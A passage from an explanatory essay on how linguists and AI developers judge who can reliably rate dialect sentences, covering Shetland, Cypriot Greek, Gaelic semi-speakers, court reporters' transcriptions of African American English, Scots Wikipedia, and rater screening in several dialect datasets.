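|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question: "Do you want anything?" | 4.90 (5) | 4.94 (5) |
| Scrambled question: "What do want you?" | 1.28 (1) | 1.38 (1) |
| Ungrammatical command with a dialect word: "Do no touch them!" | 2.75 (3) | 2.00 (1) |
| Clearly local "-n" in a question that expects an answer | 3.63 (4) | 3.73 (5) |

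The older and younger speakers agreed about sentences that were plainly good or bad and contained nothing that sounded like dialect. They differed over "Do no touch them!" In Shetland "no" means "not", but a negative command needs the single word "dunna", so "do no" is wrong in the dialect as well as in standard English. Six of the ten older speakers gave the lowest rating to at least three of the four commands of this kind. Most of the younger speakers gave ratings near the middle of the scale, as if the sentence might be good dialect that they didn't use themselves. They also gave higher ratings than the older speakers to "She hasna gone and gotten a dog, has'n she?", which uses "-n" in a way that nobody has recorded in Shetland.

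In the last row of the table, the means for older and younger speakers differ by only a tenth of a point, which hides a difference in how their ratings were distributed. More than half of the older speakers' ratings were 5, but 27.5 percent were 1 or 2, which lowered their mean. Some of these low ratings came from a woman in Lerwick, the main town, where the dialect is changing fastest. More than half of the younger speakers' ratings were 4, and only 12.5 percent were 1 or 2. Older speakers tended either to accept the form as normal or to reject it, while younger speakers mostly gave it qualified approval.

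One young woman gave "Who can'n come?!" a 4 because, although she would use "canna" herself, she had a "really broad" aunt in North Roe, in the far north of the main island, who she said definitely talked like that. Older speakers gave sentences of this kind an average rating of 2.23. An 18-year-old gave a 3 to "I no am been yet", whose word order is impossible in Shetland, and said, "I've heard it, but I wouldn't say it myself". Older speakers didn't attribute bad sentences to other people in this way, but called them "daft" or said they made no sense.

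Jamieson doubts that the younger speakers were simply unsure and avoiding commitment, because they were firm about many other sentences. Jamieson instead draws on a second sense of linguistic insecurity, from the linguist Dennis Preston, in which people believe that their variety is correct but doubt that they speak it well enough. The younger Shetlanders value the dialect as a mark of belonging and know that they use less of it than their grandparents. Accepting a doubtful sentence lets them show that they know the old dialect, although they are partly wrong about it.

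The explanation fits the comments well, but the wording of the scale probably contributed to the high ratings. As Jamieson acknowledges, a rating of 5 covered both "I say that" and "people around me say that", so someone who believed an aunt used a form had reason to rate it highly. The "do no" result also rests on only four sentences and ten people in each group. Younger speakers' beliefs about their elders are not always false. In an earlier study by Jamieson, a younger speaker said a grandfather would say "What says you?", and older speakers did report using questions like it.

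Alison Henry had noticed a related problem in 1995, in work on Belfast English. Where one community contains two slightly different grammars, people with one of them can form wrong ideas about what people with the other can say. Henry therefore advised linguists to get judgments from those who use the form in question. By that advice, a young Shetlander is a good judge of how young Shetlanders talk and a poor substitute for an older one. (Jamieson avoids calling the younger participants "semi-speakers", a term for people with only partial command of a language.)

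Pride in a dialect can also make people too strict. Cornips and Poletto warn against relying on local poets, some of whom have in effect reinvented the dialect to keep it distinct. These poets take constructions that the dialect shares with the standard for recent borrowings and reject them. In a Swiss survey, some teachers and amateur dialect experts gave answers that leaned towards the standard or overcorrected. An outsider looking for an authority on a dialect might well approach poets, teachers or amateur experts first.

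### Uncertainty about which variety a form belongs to

Both kinds of error are more likely when people cannot easily tell the two varieties apart. In *The Influence of Bilectalism and Non-standardization on the Perception of Native Grammatical Variants*, Leivada, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2017) examined this in Cyprus, where people speak Cypriot Greek at home and schools teach in Standard Modern Greek. They asked 361 people to sort 45 written sentences into standard and dialect. Thirty contained a single Cypriot element, such as a pronoun in the Cypriot position or the word *pissa* in its Cypriot sense of "chewing gum" (in standard Greek it means "tar"). The other fifteen were entirely standard.

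Greek Cypriots who had never lived in Greece made the most errors overall, even though they know both varieties. They did little better than chance on sentences that tested syntax. They made errors on over 40 percent of the sentences that depended on a word's meaning, compared with 18.5 percent for distinctively Cypriot words and 15.8 percent for word endings and verb forms. Greek Cypriots who had spent more than a year in Greece did better, but on the wholly standard sentences they still made more than twice as many errors as bilinguals.

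The study included bilinguals, who spoke Greek and a clearly separate language such as Swedish or German, to test whether knowing two systems is enough to cause confusion. They performed about as well as people who spoke only standard Greek, once the researchers set aside the pronunciation items, which the written format tested poorly. Leivada and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from having two closely related varieties, one of them without a written standard.

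The Cypriots who had not lived in Greece also marked more of the wholly standard sentences as dialect than monolinguals or bilinguals did. Leivada and colleagues attribute this to linguistic insecurity, suggesting that people anxious to show their command of the standard find dialect where there is none. That is plausible, but the study did not measure anxiety. Some of the errors may have a simpler explanation. A person who knows only standard Greek can label anything unfamiliar as dialect, but that method doesn't work for a Cypriot, who is familiar with both forms. Many Cypriots may also have learned a local version of the standard that differs from the one used in Greece.

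The task asked people to name the variety, not to say whether a sentence was acceptable, so poor scores do not show that Cypriots are poor judges of Cypriot Greek. The scores do suggest that developers should be careful about asking "Is this authentic Cypriot Greek?", because a person may use a construction every day without knowing that speakers in Athens would find it foreign.

### How fieldworkers reduce these errors

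Dialect researchers have long known that the standard language influences speakers' answers, and most of their techniques aim to reduce that influence. People adjust their speech towards the person they are talking to, so the Dutch survey that Cornips and Poletto describe recruited an assistant from each community, of similar age and social background to the participant. The assistant began with a chat in the local dialect, then translated every question into it, speaking only dialect throughout. If no such assistant is available, interviewing in the next closest variety may be a bad substitute. In parts of northern Italy with a prestigious regional dialect, interviewers who used it influenced people's answers more than interviewers who used standard Italian. Speakers felt that standard Italian was too different from their own dialect for the two to mix.

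Spoken sentences help speakers judge their own dialect because people learn to write at school, along with the rules of the standard. People writing in a dialect also tend to worry about spelling and pay less attention to grammar. But writing has the advantage of making people divide speech into words. Venetian "a riva" and Italian "arriva" both mean "arrives" and sound alike, so it is only clear that the Venetian "a" is a separate pronoun when a speaker writes the form as two words.

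Short scenarios help speakers judge a form, as they do in other judgment tasks, and so do example sentences that fit how the form is normally used. In the eastern Midland, for example, "anymore" tends to express a complaint. Labov describes how a fieldworker, Guy Lowman, got inconsistent answers with a neutral example and much more consistent ones after switching to "Farmers are pretty scarce around here anymore". Word choice also affects judgments. On a German questionnaire, one man from the Rhineland rejected every version of a sentence, including one that his dialect allows, because nobody there used the word *herrlich* ("pleasantly"). The researchers learned his reason only because the questionnaire had space for comments.

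The easiest fix may be to change the question. Cornips and Poletto recommend asking "Do you ever encounter this in the local dialect?" rather than whether a sentence is grammatical. This wording lets people report a form they have heard without defending it or admitting that they use it. The Dutch survey listed six possible orders for the verbs in "I know that Jan must be able to work hard". Participants said whether they encountered each one and rated how common it was from 1 to 5. Listing the alternatives also helps with optional forms, which people seldom volunteer.

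Cornips and Poletto caution that a "yes" to a question about what other people say is not hard evidence. Jamieson's Shetland interviews show one reason. They used a local interviewer, recorded speech, scenarios and a scale that mentioned the community's usage, but the younger speakers still accepted too much. Asking about other people makes it easier to admit to a stigmatized form, but it also invites guesses about how those people speak. Asking "Would you say this?" and "Who else would?" separately would probably be safer. The younger Shetlanders' comments suggest that many would have answered "no" to the first question. But Jack Greenberg would also have answered "no" about "anymore", and only a recording of his speech could show that he was wrong.

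When people's reports about their speech conflict with how they actually speak, Labov's rule is to trust the speech if it is the more consistent of the two. Childs (2025), in *Sociosyntax and the weight of the linguistic within sociolinguistics*, objects that a mismatch is no more a reason to discard judgments than to discard recordings. Recordings cannot show that a form is impossible. A search of more than 720,000 words of Belfast English found only three examples of the "after" perfect (as in "I'm after eating", meaning "I have just eaten"), a well-established local construction. A single interview is even weaker evidence of what one person knows. Rickford (1987), in *The Haves and Have Nots*, recommends recording each speaker several times with different people and also asking for their judgments.

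### Conversation or questionnaire

Most of these techniques try to make judgments more uniform, so that researchers can compare people or places. Henry (2005), in *Non-standard dialects and linguistic data*, argues that this is the wrong priority for anyone trying to establish a speaker's grammar. Henry compared judgments from nine speakers of Belfast English with 130 hours of recorded speech, for sentences such as "There's three people coming to the party", where standard English would have "are". The recordings showed how often people used the construction, and the judgments showed which forms were impossible and which were merely rare. Henry concludes that, for such varieties, the informal way linguists usually collect judgments is better than formal methods at finding out what a speaker's grammar allows.

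One of Henry's speakers rejected the sentence about the party because three people seemed too few for a party, not because of the grammar. On a questionnaire, the rejection would have looked like a preference for standard "are". An interviewer who hears the reason can change the number and ask again. Childs describes informal work as a cycle in which the linguist finds out the reason for a judgment and then constructs a new sentence to test that explanation.

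In informal questioning, an interviewer who expects a particular answer can lead a speaker towards it. The method also does not show how widely a judgment is shared. It can be combined with formal ratings, though. Jamieson gave everyone the same 400 recorded sentences to rate and let them talk about their ratings. The ratings alone would not have shown that a 4 often meant "I don't say this, but my aunt does". These interviews took up to two hours per person. For a small variety, a developer could hold a few of them before writing a questionnaire for a larger group, to learn which sentences people are likely to reject for the wrong reason.

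## Who counts as a speaker

All of these methods depend on finding the right people to ask. Linguists usually look for native speakers, roughly meaning people who have spoken a language or dialect since early childhood. *The validity of speaker judgments*, a chapter in an online linguistics textbook, explains that they do this because young children learn the rules of a language unconsciously, while people who learn it later may judge its sentences partly by the rules of their first language. A developer who needs raters for a dialect would probably start with the same requirement. But "native speaker" covers several properties, and many people have only some of them.

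### What the label covers

When people call someone a native speaker of a variety, they may mean any of the following:

- Age: the person learned it in early childhood.
- Family: the person's parents spoke it at home.
- Current use: the person still speaks it regularly.
- Proficiency: the person speaks and understands it well.
- Identity: the person feels that it is their language.
- Recognition: other people accept the person as a speaker.

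Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, collected definitions from published research and found that they use different criteria. One study of Swedish required participants to have spoken only Swedish at home as children, had all their schooling in Swedish and always lived where it was the majority language. Another definition includes "native" pronunciation and a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. In one Pueblo community in the United States, members are more likely to count someone as a speaker if that person has an important religious or political role.

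These definitions all fit a person who grew up with one language and never moved away. They conflict for heritage speakers, who grow up with a minority language at home while another language dominates outside. In an example profile from Cheng and colleagues, Amy was born in Hong Kong, moved to Toronto at two and spoke only Cantonese until preschool. At 23 she uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents. Cantonese is her first language and her family's language, but she no longer considers herself fluent in it. She doesn't fully identify as a native speaker of either language.

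People who leave a community and come back can also have the right family and birthplace without being proficient in the language. In Chateh, a settlement of the Dene Tha people in northwestern Alberta, almost everyone over 40 speaks the Dene language fluently. Boltokova, in *Will the Real Semi-Speaker Please Stand Up?*, reports that the few exceptions moved there from elsewhere or went to school away from home and later returned. A recruiter who asked only about age and ancestry would probably accept those who returned.

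A strict age-of-acquisition requirement excludes most sign language users. According to the textbook chapter, about 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children don't learn to sign until they go to school. The chapter discusses whether a linguist should work with one of the few people who signed from birth or with a more typical signer. Cheng and colleagues describe an even later learner, Angel, who moved from Manila to the United States in her thirties. She learned American Sign Language from her wife, from online videos and in Deaf social settings, and it is now the language she uses most with her family, friends and colleagues.

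Other people have everything on the list except recognition as native speakers. The textbook chapter quotes Nuzhat Amin, a speaker of Pakistani English in Canada, who wrote in 1997 that English was the language she knew best. Her colleagues, including English teachers and linguists, still often treated her as a non-native speaker. Amin attributed this to her accent and to not being white.

People who grew up with both a dialect and the standard may be native speakers of both, so the label "native speaker" also doesn't show which one they have in mind when they judge a sentence. The Black students in Labov's survey and the Greek Cypriots who misclassified sentences would probably have met most definitions of a native speaker.

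### Measuring experience instead

Some linguists want to stop using the label "native speaker" altogether. *Rejecting nativeness to produce a more accurate and just Linguistics* (Birkeland, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that nativeness is a cluster of beliefs about language and not an objective category. *What does "Native speaker" mean, anyway?*, a 2021 blog post by the linguists Devin Grammon and Anna Babel, traces the idea to nineteenth-century European nationalism and colonialism. It argues that Europeans used the idea to claim that their national languages belonged to them and not to the colonized people who had also learned them. *Finding our ROLE* (Namboodiripad, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to education and clinical testing, arguing that such labels introduce bias there.

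A term's history does not show that it is useless today, as several readers objected in the comments on the blog post. The practical argument against it is more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues describe a man who spent his first 35 years in places where Hindi-Urdu was dominant, heard it growing up and studied in it at school. He gave himself the top rating for comfort in speaking, understanding, reading and writing it. But he answered "no" when asked whether he was a native speaker of Hindi-Urdu, and "no" again for English, so he would not have replied to an advertisement for native speakers.

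Translating "native language" can make the problem worse. The usual Russian phrase suggests birth and homeland, and Soviet policy tied languages to national republics. Cheng and colleagues say that people in Kyrgyzstan may therefore name Kyrgyz as their native language even if they learned Russian in early childhood and now mostly speak it.

They recommend asking about the particular kinds of experience that matter for a study. Their suggested questions include these:

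| Property | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Age | When did you start learning it? |
| Childhood use | How much of the time did you hear and speak it with your family? |
| Current use | How often do you use it at home, at work and with friends? |
| Comfort | How comfortable are you speaking, understanding, reading and writing it, from 1 to 7? |
| Identity | How strongly do you agree that it is your mother tongue? |

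A developer would have to ask other speakers about recognition, because applicants may not know how their community regards them.

A later experiment, reported in *Moving past indirect proxies for language experience* (Cheng, Kramer and colleagues, 2022), tested whether such questions work better than the label. The researchers analysed data from 65 Hindi-Urdu speakers, most of them living in South Asia or North America. Participants rated 93 recorded sentences from 1 to 7 and reported how much they had used Hindi-Urdu as children, how much they used it now and how comfortable they were with it. The researchers then built statistical models that each used one kind of information to predict the ratings, and compared how well the models predicted ratings that had not been used to fit them.

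Comfort gave the best predictions for 39 sentences, about half of them ungrammatical. Calling oneself a native speaker was a worse predictor by 2.7 standard errors, and residential history by 3.6. A difference of more than two standard errors counted as reliable. A second comparison, on word order, was inconclusive.

This is good evidence against relying on the label, but it doesn't show that every direct question is better. Current use of Hindi-Urdu was the worst of the eight predictors for the 39 sentences. The sample was also small, and Hindi-Urdu has well-established written standards. Comfort could be a poor measure of how well speakers know a stigmatized variety, since people who have often heard that their speech is wrong may say they are uncomfortable with it even if they know it well. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2021 that multilingual people tend to underrate their abilities for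 this reason.

The 2022 data support asking about each skill separately. One group of nine participants averaged 86 out of 100 for comfort in understanding Hindi-Urdu, 55 for speaking it and 27 for reading and writing it. People like this might judge recorded speech well but a chatbot's written answers poorly.

Measurements can also disagree. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that used four measures of language dominance on 29 Spanish-English bilinguals. Twenty of them fell into different categories depending on the measure. A developer who replaces "native speaker" with a single test score may therefore still be drawing an arbitrary boundary.

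*Decentering the colonial native speaker* (Grammon and Babel, 2024) examines Quechua speakers' own views of who counts as a speaker, which differ from the assumptions linguists usually make. Knowing these views could help a developer decide whom a community would trust, although a trusted person may still be wrong about a particular sentence.

### Why some criterion is still needed

Even without the label "native speaker", some people are better judges of a language than others. In a comment on the 2021 blog post, the linguist Mark Liberman agreed that the term covers too much, but pointed out that people who have spoken a language since childhood usually know something clearly different from what most adult learners know. Another commenter, Jenny Chu, wrote that after half an hour with a Hungarian textbook she could identify some sentences as wrong, but that a native speaker feels when a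 sentence is wrong.

Outsiders can reason carefully from the rules of a related variety and still form a false hypothesis about a dialect's grammar. In a blog post about their research on American courts, Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal that involved the sentence "he finna shoot me". The judge claimed that nobody could tell whether it referred to the past or the present, because it contained no form of "to be". But African American English lets speakers leave out "is" and not "was", so the sentence has to mean "he is about to shoot me". The judge's conclusion would have been reasonable if speakers could leave out both. In an under-documented variety, later researchers may repeat a mistake like this without checking it, as one researcher did with the disputed Hebrew judgment about "a brown Swiss cow".

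The two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest. Critics of "native speaker" still ask when people learned a language and how they use it, and defenders like Liberman accept that the label is too crude. They mainly disagree about whether childhood acquisition should be a requirement or one piece of evidence among several. For a dialect that people learn almost entirely at home, early and continued exposure is probably the best available sign that someone knows the less obvious rules. But a recruiter can ask about exposure directly, and someone who learned the dialect late may still have years of exposure to it.

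### The semi-speakers of East Sutherland

Even people who grew up in a community and heard its language every day may know it only partly. The American linguist Nancy Dorian studied many such people in the fishing villages of Golspie, Brora and Embo in the far north of Scotland. According to Argenter (2026), Dorian joined the Linguistic Survey of Scotland in 1963, and the survey sent her to record the area's little-known Gaelic dialect. She found more than 200 speakers, which surprised scholars of Celtic languages. A university tribute quoted in *Nancy Dorian's "Greatest Hits"* contrasts her approach with that of traditional dialectologists, who looked for "non-mobile old rural male" speakers. Dorian also studied younger and less fluent people.

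Dorian called the least fluent Gaelic speakers semi-speakers. They could get by in the language, but fluent speakers noticed their mistakes. Boltokova explains that Dorian considered them a problem for research because a linguist from outside cannot easily tell them from fluent speakers, and may therefore overestimate the health of the language or describe its grammar wrongly. Some linguists have also complained about semi-speakers who present themselves as good speakers so that visiting researchers will hire them. Paid rating work could create the same incentive.

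Dorian attributed the changes in the dialect mainly to social causes. In *Structure, use, and syntactic ecology in language obsolescence* (2017), the linguist David Adger re-examined some of her data and proposed a grammatical explanation. Several constructions that seem unrelated in English disappeared together. In Gaelic, "hitting me" is literally "at my hitting", and one way to say "I was hit" is literally "my hitting went". Gaelic can also use the word for "my" directly with things that belong closely to a person, such as a hand, but it uses a different construction for most possessions.

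These constructions all depend on the same possessive forms. In Adger's summary of the argument, the grammatical features behind those forms weakened, and speakers replaced each construction with one that the rest of their grammar allowed. If speakers had simply been copying English, the dialect should have become more like English. Adger argues that these changes are mysterious on that view but make sense as results of a single change within Gaelic.

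If Adger is right, speakers who had lost the older constructions were still following rules. But the argument covers only some of Dorian's data, so it does not show that every mistake a semi-speaker makes is systematic. It also does not show that semi-speakers can report how their grandparents spoke, which Jamieson's younger Shetlanders could not do.

The comparison a researcher chooses can also exaggerate how much speakers have lost. In *Redefining language death* (2020), Bousquette and Putnam found that the grammar of dying German varieties spoken by emigrants' descendants had often simplified very little from the dialects the emigrants brought with them. It looked more reduced beside Standard German, which was the wrong comparison. A rater who knows only Standard German could easily mistake an old dialect form for a sign that the speaker was forgetting the language.

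In later work on East Sutherland, Dorian found that neither full fluency nor obvious gaps in a person's Gaelic reliably predicted how conservative their grammar was or how well they communicated. A developer looking for someone who knows the traditional forms would do better to test for those forms than to choose the most fluent person.

### Older speakers or today's majority

If older and younger speakers follow different rules, a developer has to decide whose rules the model should learn. Choosing the oldest fluent speakers makes more sense for a record of the traditional dialect than for a chatbot that people will use today, especially where most younger speakers are semi-speakers.

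Only a small fraction of the about 150 pupils at the school Boltokova visited in Chateh could keep up a conversation entirely in Dene. Yet all the pupils she interviewed considered themselves real speakers and seemed convinced that their friends spoke it often and well. Boltokova argues that linguists and activists should count such people as speakers, because telling them they don't qualify may discourage them from using the language at all. The adults blamed the children's attitudes for the spread of English, but Boltokova noticed that most adults switched to English whenever their children were present.

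This is a sound argument about who belongs to a language community, but it does not make the pupils good judges of Dene grammar, since they were apparently mistaken about how well their friends spoke. A developer could give the pupils a say in whether a model should write in Dene and what it should be used for, and ask fluent adults whether its sentences are correct.

Older speakers can also be stricter than actual usage warrants. Linguists call the wish to keep a language free of borrowed words and recent changes purism. In *Purism vs. Compromise in Language Revitalization and Language Revival* (1994), Dorian argued that severe purism among older speakers can discourage younger ones, as it had among speakers of Nahuatl in Mexico. In Ireland, educated revivalists wanted historically correct Irish, while the remaining native speakers wanted Irish that sounded natural locally. Dorian suggested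 that a threatened language may be more likely to survive if its speakers accept some structural change, and cited Pennsylvania German and a community of Irish speakers in Belfast as evidence.

The standard that purists defend may never have existed. Grammon and Babel observe that people often imagine the ideal speaker of an indigenous language as someone from an earlier generation or a remote place who knew no other language. The speakers who are available then seem inadequate by comparison.

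An older Gaelic speaker may reject a sentence only because it contains an English loanword that fluent speakers use every day. Recordings of older speakers talking to one another would show whether they use the word themselves.

Neither age group covers everyone who uses a language. Soillse, a Gaelic research network, uses the term "new speakers" for people who did not learn Gaelic at home but now speak it competently and use it actively. They may be good judges of a chatbot that writes general modern Gaelic, but without long contact with East Sutherland, they would have little basis for judging the dialect that Dorian recorded there.

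### Professional credentials

A developer who cannot decide who counts as a speaker might look for a professional qualification instead. Court reporters seem a good choice because they transcribe speech for a living and many hear African American English at work. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately court reporters in Philadelphia transcribed African American English. Certifying organizations require 95 or 98 percent accuracy but do not test candidates on non-standard dialects.

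The 27 participants made up a third of the city's official court reporters. The researchers recorded nine native speakers of African American English, four women and five men, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City. Each read 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences covered 13 grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the missing "is", and combinations of them. The court reporters heard each sentence twice at high volume, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe it and also paraphrase it in "classroom English", though paraphrasing is not part of their job.

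| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Whole sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5% |
| Sentences in which errors changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

No participant reached 95 percent on any measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the researchers classed 11 percent of the transcriptions as gibberish. One court reporter heard "He a delivery man" and wrote "he's Larry, man". Another transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood", which means he usually isn't there, as "We going to be in this neighborhood".

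The sentences lacked the context of a trial, which probably made paraphrasing harder. But the participants said the audio was clearer than what they usually hear in court and that they had more than enough time. The certification figure comes from a different kind of test, based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, so the gap between 95 and 82.9 percent does not precisely measure the effect of dialect. Still, the errors show that many of these professionals misunderstood the grammar.

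Some participants transcribed every word correctly but then gave a completely wrong paraphrase. The reverse also happened in a few cases. A developer therefore cannot assume that raters who can copy a text accurately or read it aloud also understand it.

Race was not a good substitute for knowledge of the variety. Jones and Kalbfeld found that Black court reporters did not significantly outperform white ones, although weak evidence suggested that Black reporters understood the accents better. The study had only 27 participants, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Black participants often explained that they "don't speak like that", and Jones and Kalbfeld suggest that neighbourhood and attitudes to the variety may account for the result. One white participant correctly interpreted stressed "BIN" every time. Neither education nor years of experience made a significant difference.

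All of the participants wanted to improve. Jones and Kalbfeld don't describe them as hostile, and blame training that did not match the work. But many participants also wished that the speakers used "better" English, and blamed the speakers for sentences that the participants had failed to understand. People who rate AI output without the relevant knowledge may likewise report their own comprehension problems as faults in the text.

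### Scots Wikipedia

Relying on people to declare their own competence can fail on a much larger scale. Wikipedia has editions in hundreds of languages, and generally anyone can write for them without proving that they know the language. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that a prolific editor of the Scots edition did not speak Scots, a language closely related to English. The editor was an American teenager who had begun contributing as a child and had written more than 20,000 articles. Estimates of the editor's share of the edition ranged from about a third to almost half.

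Many of the articles were essentially English with Scots-looking spellings and words from an online dictionary. Someone who didn't know Scots could easily have believed they were real Scots. The editor appears to have meant well and was distressed by the discovery. A few fluent readers could have spotted the problem quickly, but the edition had too few active editors who knew Scots, and the articles stayed online for years.

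By then AI developers had already used the text. Google trained Multilingual BERT, a language model released in 2018, on the hundred largest Wikipedias, including the Scots one. For many small languages, Wikipedia is among the largest collections of text online, so a single editor can considerably influence what a model learns.

Machine translation has since made it easier to write in a language one doesn't know. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025. He deleted most of the articles. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models that learn from such articles may produce worse translations, which other people can then paste into Wikipedia.

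Text of this kind can also make a competent rater look unreliable. In 2019, a fluent Scots speaker might have rejected many sentences found across thousands of Scots Wikipedia articles. A developer who used Scots Wikipedia to check the speaker's judgments could easily have concluded that the speaker didn't know Scots.

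## How AI projects recruit and screen raters

Unlike Wikipedia, most AI projects that collect judgments about language screen applicants before they start work. Recruiters may look at where people live, ask which variety they speak, require a certificate, hold an interview, set a quiz or hire linguistics students. Each method admits some people who don't know the variety and turns away some who do. The best-documented cases are published datasets rather than companies' private training work. For several of these datasets, people translated or checked sentences instead of rating AI output, but recruiters still had to find out who knew the variety.

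### Where people live

Residence is an easy requirement to enforce because a recruiter can check an address without knowing anything about the local dialect. For *INDIC-DIALECT*, Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the regions where 11 dialects related to Hindi and Odia are spoken. Two native speakers of each dialect translated 1,000 Hindi sentences into it, and one expert per dialect checked the results. Sharma and colleagues do not describe any test of the translators' dialect or explain what made someone an expert.

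An address in the right district is much better evidence that someone speaks a local variety than an address in the right country. Living in Britain, for example, is almost no evidence that someone speaks the Shetland dialect. But even screening by district admits newcomers who may not speak the variety and excludes speakers who have moved away.

Before the main work, two native speakers of each dialect independently annotated a 5 percent sample. Their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no more than chance would produce), but both could still have leaned towards the standard in the same way. Sharma and colleagues print one sentence, "My teacher explained how cosmic rays are formed", in all 11 dialects. The version for Meerut, in Uttar Pradesh, is identical to the standard Hindi. It may be correct, since people probably discuss cosmic rays in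 the vocabulary they learned at school, or the translator may have copied the standard. A reader who doesn't know the dialect cannot tell which. The version for Ganjami, a dialect of Odia, is instead about scientists publishing a report on climate change. That looks like a mix-up in preparing the example rather than a translator's mistake, but anyone who read Odia could have caught it.

### What people say about themselves

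In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. To judge which outputs sounded more dialectal, they chose two native or near-native speakers of each variety, based on self-reported familiarity. Five of the six were men, and none was a dialect specialist. They say they paid any annotators "who were not authors of this work", which suggests that some of the raters were authors, but not how many.

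The raters did not know which model had produced each text, so any author among them could not simply favour a preferred method. But an author would know which dialect features the training was supposed to produce, and might look for those instead of judging whether the text sounded like someone from Yorkshire or Melbourne.

Each rater made 100 judgments. The two Australian raters agreed about as often as chance would predict, averaging 0.02 on AC1, an agreement measure that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The Northern British pair averaged 0.44 and the Indian pair about 0.1. When the Indian raters were asked to pick the most dialectal of three responses, they made the same choice 3 times out of 25, while guessing would have produced about 8 matches.

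Even qualified raters may have agreed poorly if the texts were hard to tell apart. Using an automatic search, Painter and colleagues found dialect features in only 3.3 percent of the Australian outputs, compared with 10 percent of the Northern British ones and 37.7 percent of the Indian ones. A lack of features therefore does not explain why the Indian pair agreed less than the British pair. English also varies a great deal across India, so two people who both say they know "Indian English" may have different regions in mind.

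Asking people which variety they speak also excludes some who know it well, like the Hindi-Urdu speaker who would not call himself a native speaker, and admits some who misjudge it, like the young Shetlanders.

### Certificates and interviews

A developer who needs raters in dozens of languages usually hires a vendor, a company that supplies workers for such tasks. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, used a vendor to collect ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. The vendor supplied three raters for each variety, verified their identity and location, and required them to pass its own fluency certification. Where possible, it recruited raters in places where the language is the one commonly spoken.

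Whitehouse and colleagues do not say what the certification tested. Most of the 47 varieties are national standards, such as German, Mexican Spanish and Australian English, and a vendor can base tests of these on published grammars and school examinations. Egyptian Arabic typed in Latin letters is one of the few exceptions. For a variety like that, the vendor has to write its own test and find someone competent to mark it.

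The project also hired one expert in each of 43 varieties, after a 30-minute interview with a specialist. An interviewer who knows the variety can follow up a strange answer, as Henry did in Belfast, but one who knows only the standard may mark down the best dialect speakers. Wherever an expert had rated an answer, Whitehouse and colleagues treated that rating as correct instead of using the other raters' average. One person's sense of good Nepali or good Mexican Spanish could therefore become the reference for training and testing AI judges.

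Both groups also took practice tests on the four qualities they would rate, such as fluency and tone. Anyone who scored below the pass mark of 80 percent received more training. The examples were in English, whatever language the person would rate, so the tests could show whether raters applied the guidelines as the researchers intended, but not whether they knew Nepali.

The number of participants is also unclear. Three vendor raters for each of 47 varieties makes 141, or 184 with the experts. A table in the paper lists 1,934 annotators, but that total combines four separate tasks, so it may count the same people several times. A conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues mentions more than 450.

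Vendors also supply people for work on dialects. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), a language service company translated 3,135 exam questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Native or near-native speakers did the translations, native speakers reviewed them, and an adjudicator settled disagreements. The researchers then had other native speakers rate a sample of 32 questions in each dialect on a scale of 1 to 5. The Emirati translations scored lowest, at 3.94, and some of them favoured Saudi words over more common local ones. The Emirati and Syrian teams had to revise their work.

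The Saudi words may have come from translators who spoke Saudi Arabic, or from Emiratis who also use those words or thought them more suitable for an exam. Altakrori and colleagues write that annotators "from different dialectal backgrounds" reviewed the data, so some may have reviewed dialects other than their own. The company's own native reviewers had let the words through, and a second group of speakers, whom the company had not chosen, found the problem.

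### A dialect quiz

Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) did test applicants on their dialect. Their paper, *DialectGen*, measures whether AI image and video generators can handle dialect words. They collected words from dialect dictionaries, had the language model GPT-4o write scene descriptions using the standard American equivalents, and then swapped in the dialect words. For example, "brand new sneakers" became "brand new kicks" for African American English. They needed speakers of five dialects (African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English) to check that both versions meant the same thing.

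Zhou and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Applicants named their dialect, then took a quiz in which they judged ten sentences with non-standard grammar, such as "It's only five mile away", each shown with a standard translation. They were told to judge by the rules of their own variety and not by social acceptability, a sensible precaution because people often reject forms they use. The quiz matched each applicant to at most one dialect, and only those whose result matched the dialect they had named were hired.

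Zhou and colleagues hired 17 people, who checked 3,276 pairs of descriptions, with two people judging each pair, and removed 35.9 percent. This is good evidence that dictionaries and a language model are not enough to produce usable dialect text, but it does not mean that all the removed text was wrong. A pair was kept only if both raters said that the dialect version made sense, that it matched the standard one, and that an American could not reasonably misread it. An "I don't know" from either rater also removed the pair. "A woman playing football" is correct British English for a woman playing soccer, but Zhou and colleagues used it as an example of what to flag, because Americans might picture a different game.

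The quiz was probably better at excluding complete outsiders than at finding people who could do the job, because it tested grammar and the job depended on vocabulary. Someone can know that "five mile" is normal in their dialect without knowing that "whip" can mean a car in African American English. Speakers of several varieties say "five mile", so accepting it does not show which one a person speaks. Once hired, raters could also consult any outside source, so a careful outsider with a good dialect dictionary might have answered many of the questions correctly.

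### Linguistics training

Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) hired 15 linguistics undergraduates for *5-DIALECTS-BN*, a project on five regional dialects of Bangla (Bengali), with three "native/proficient" speakers for each dialect. "Proficient" could include students who learned the dialect later or know it only from relatives.

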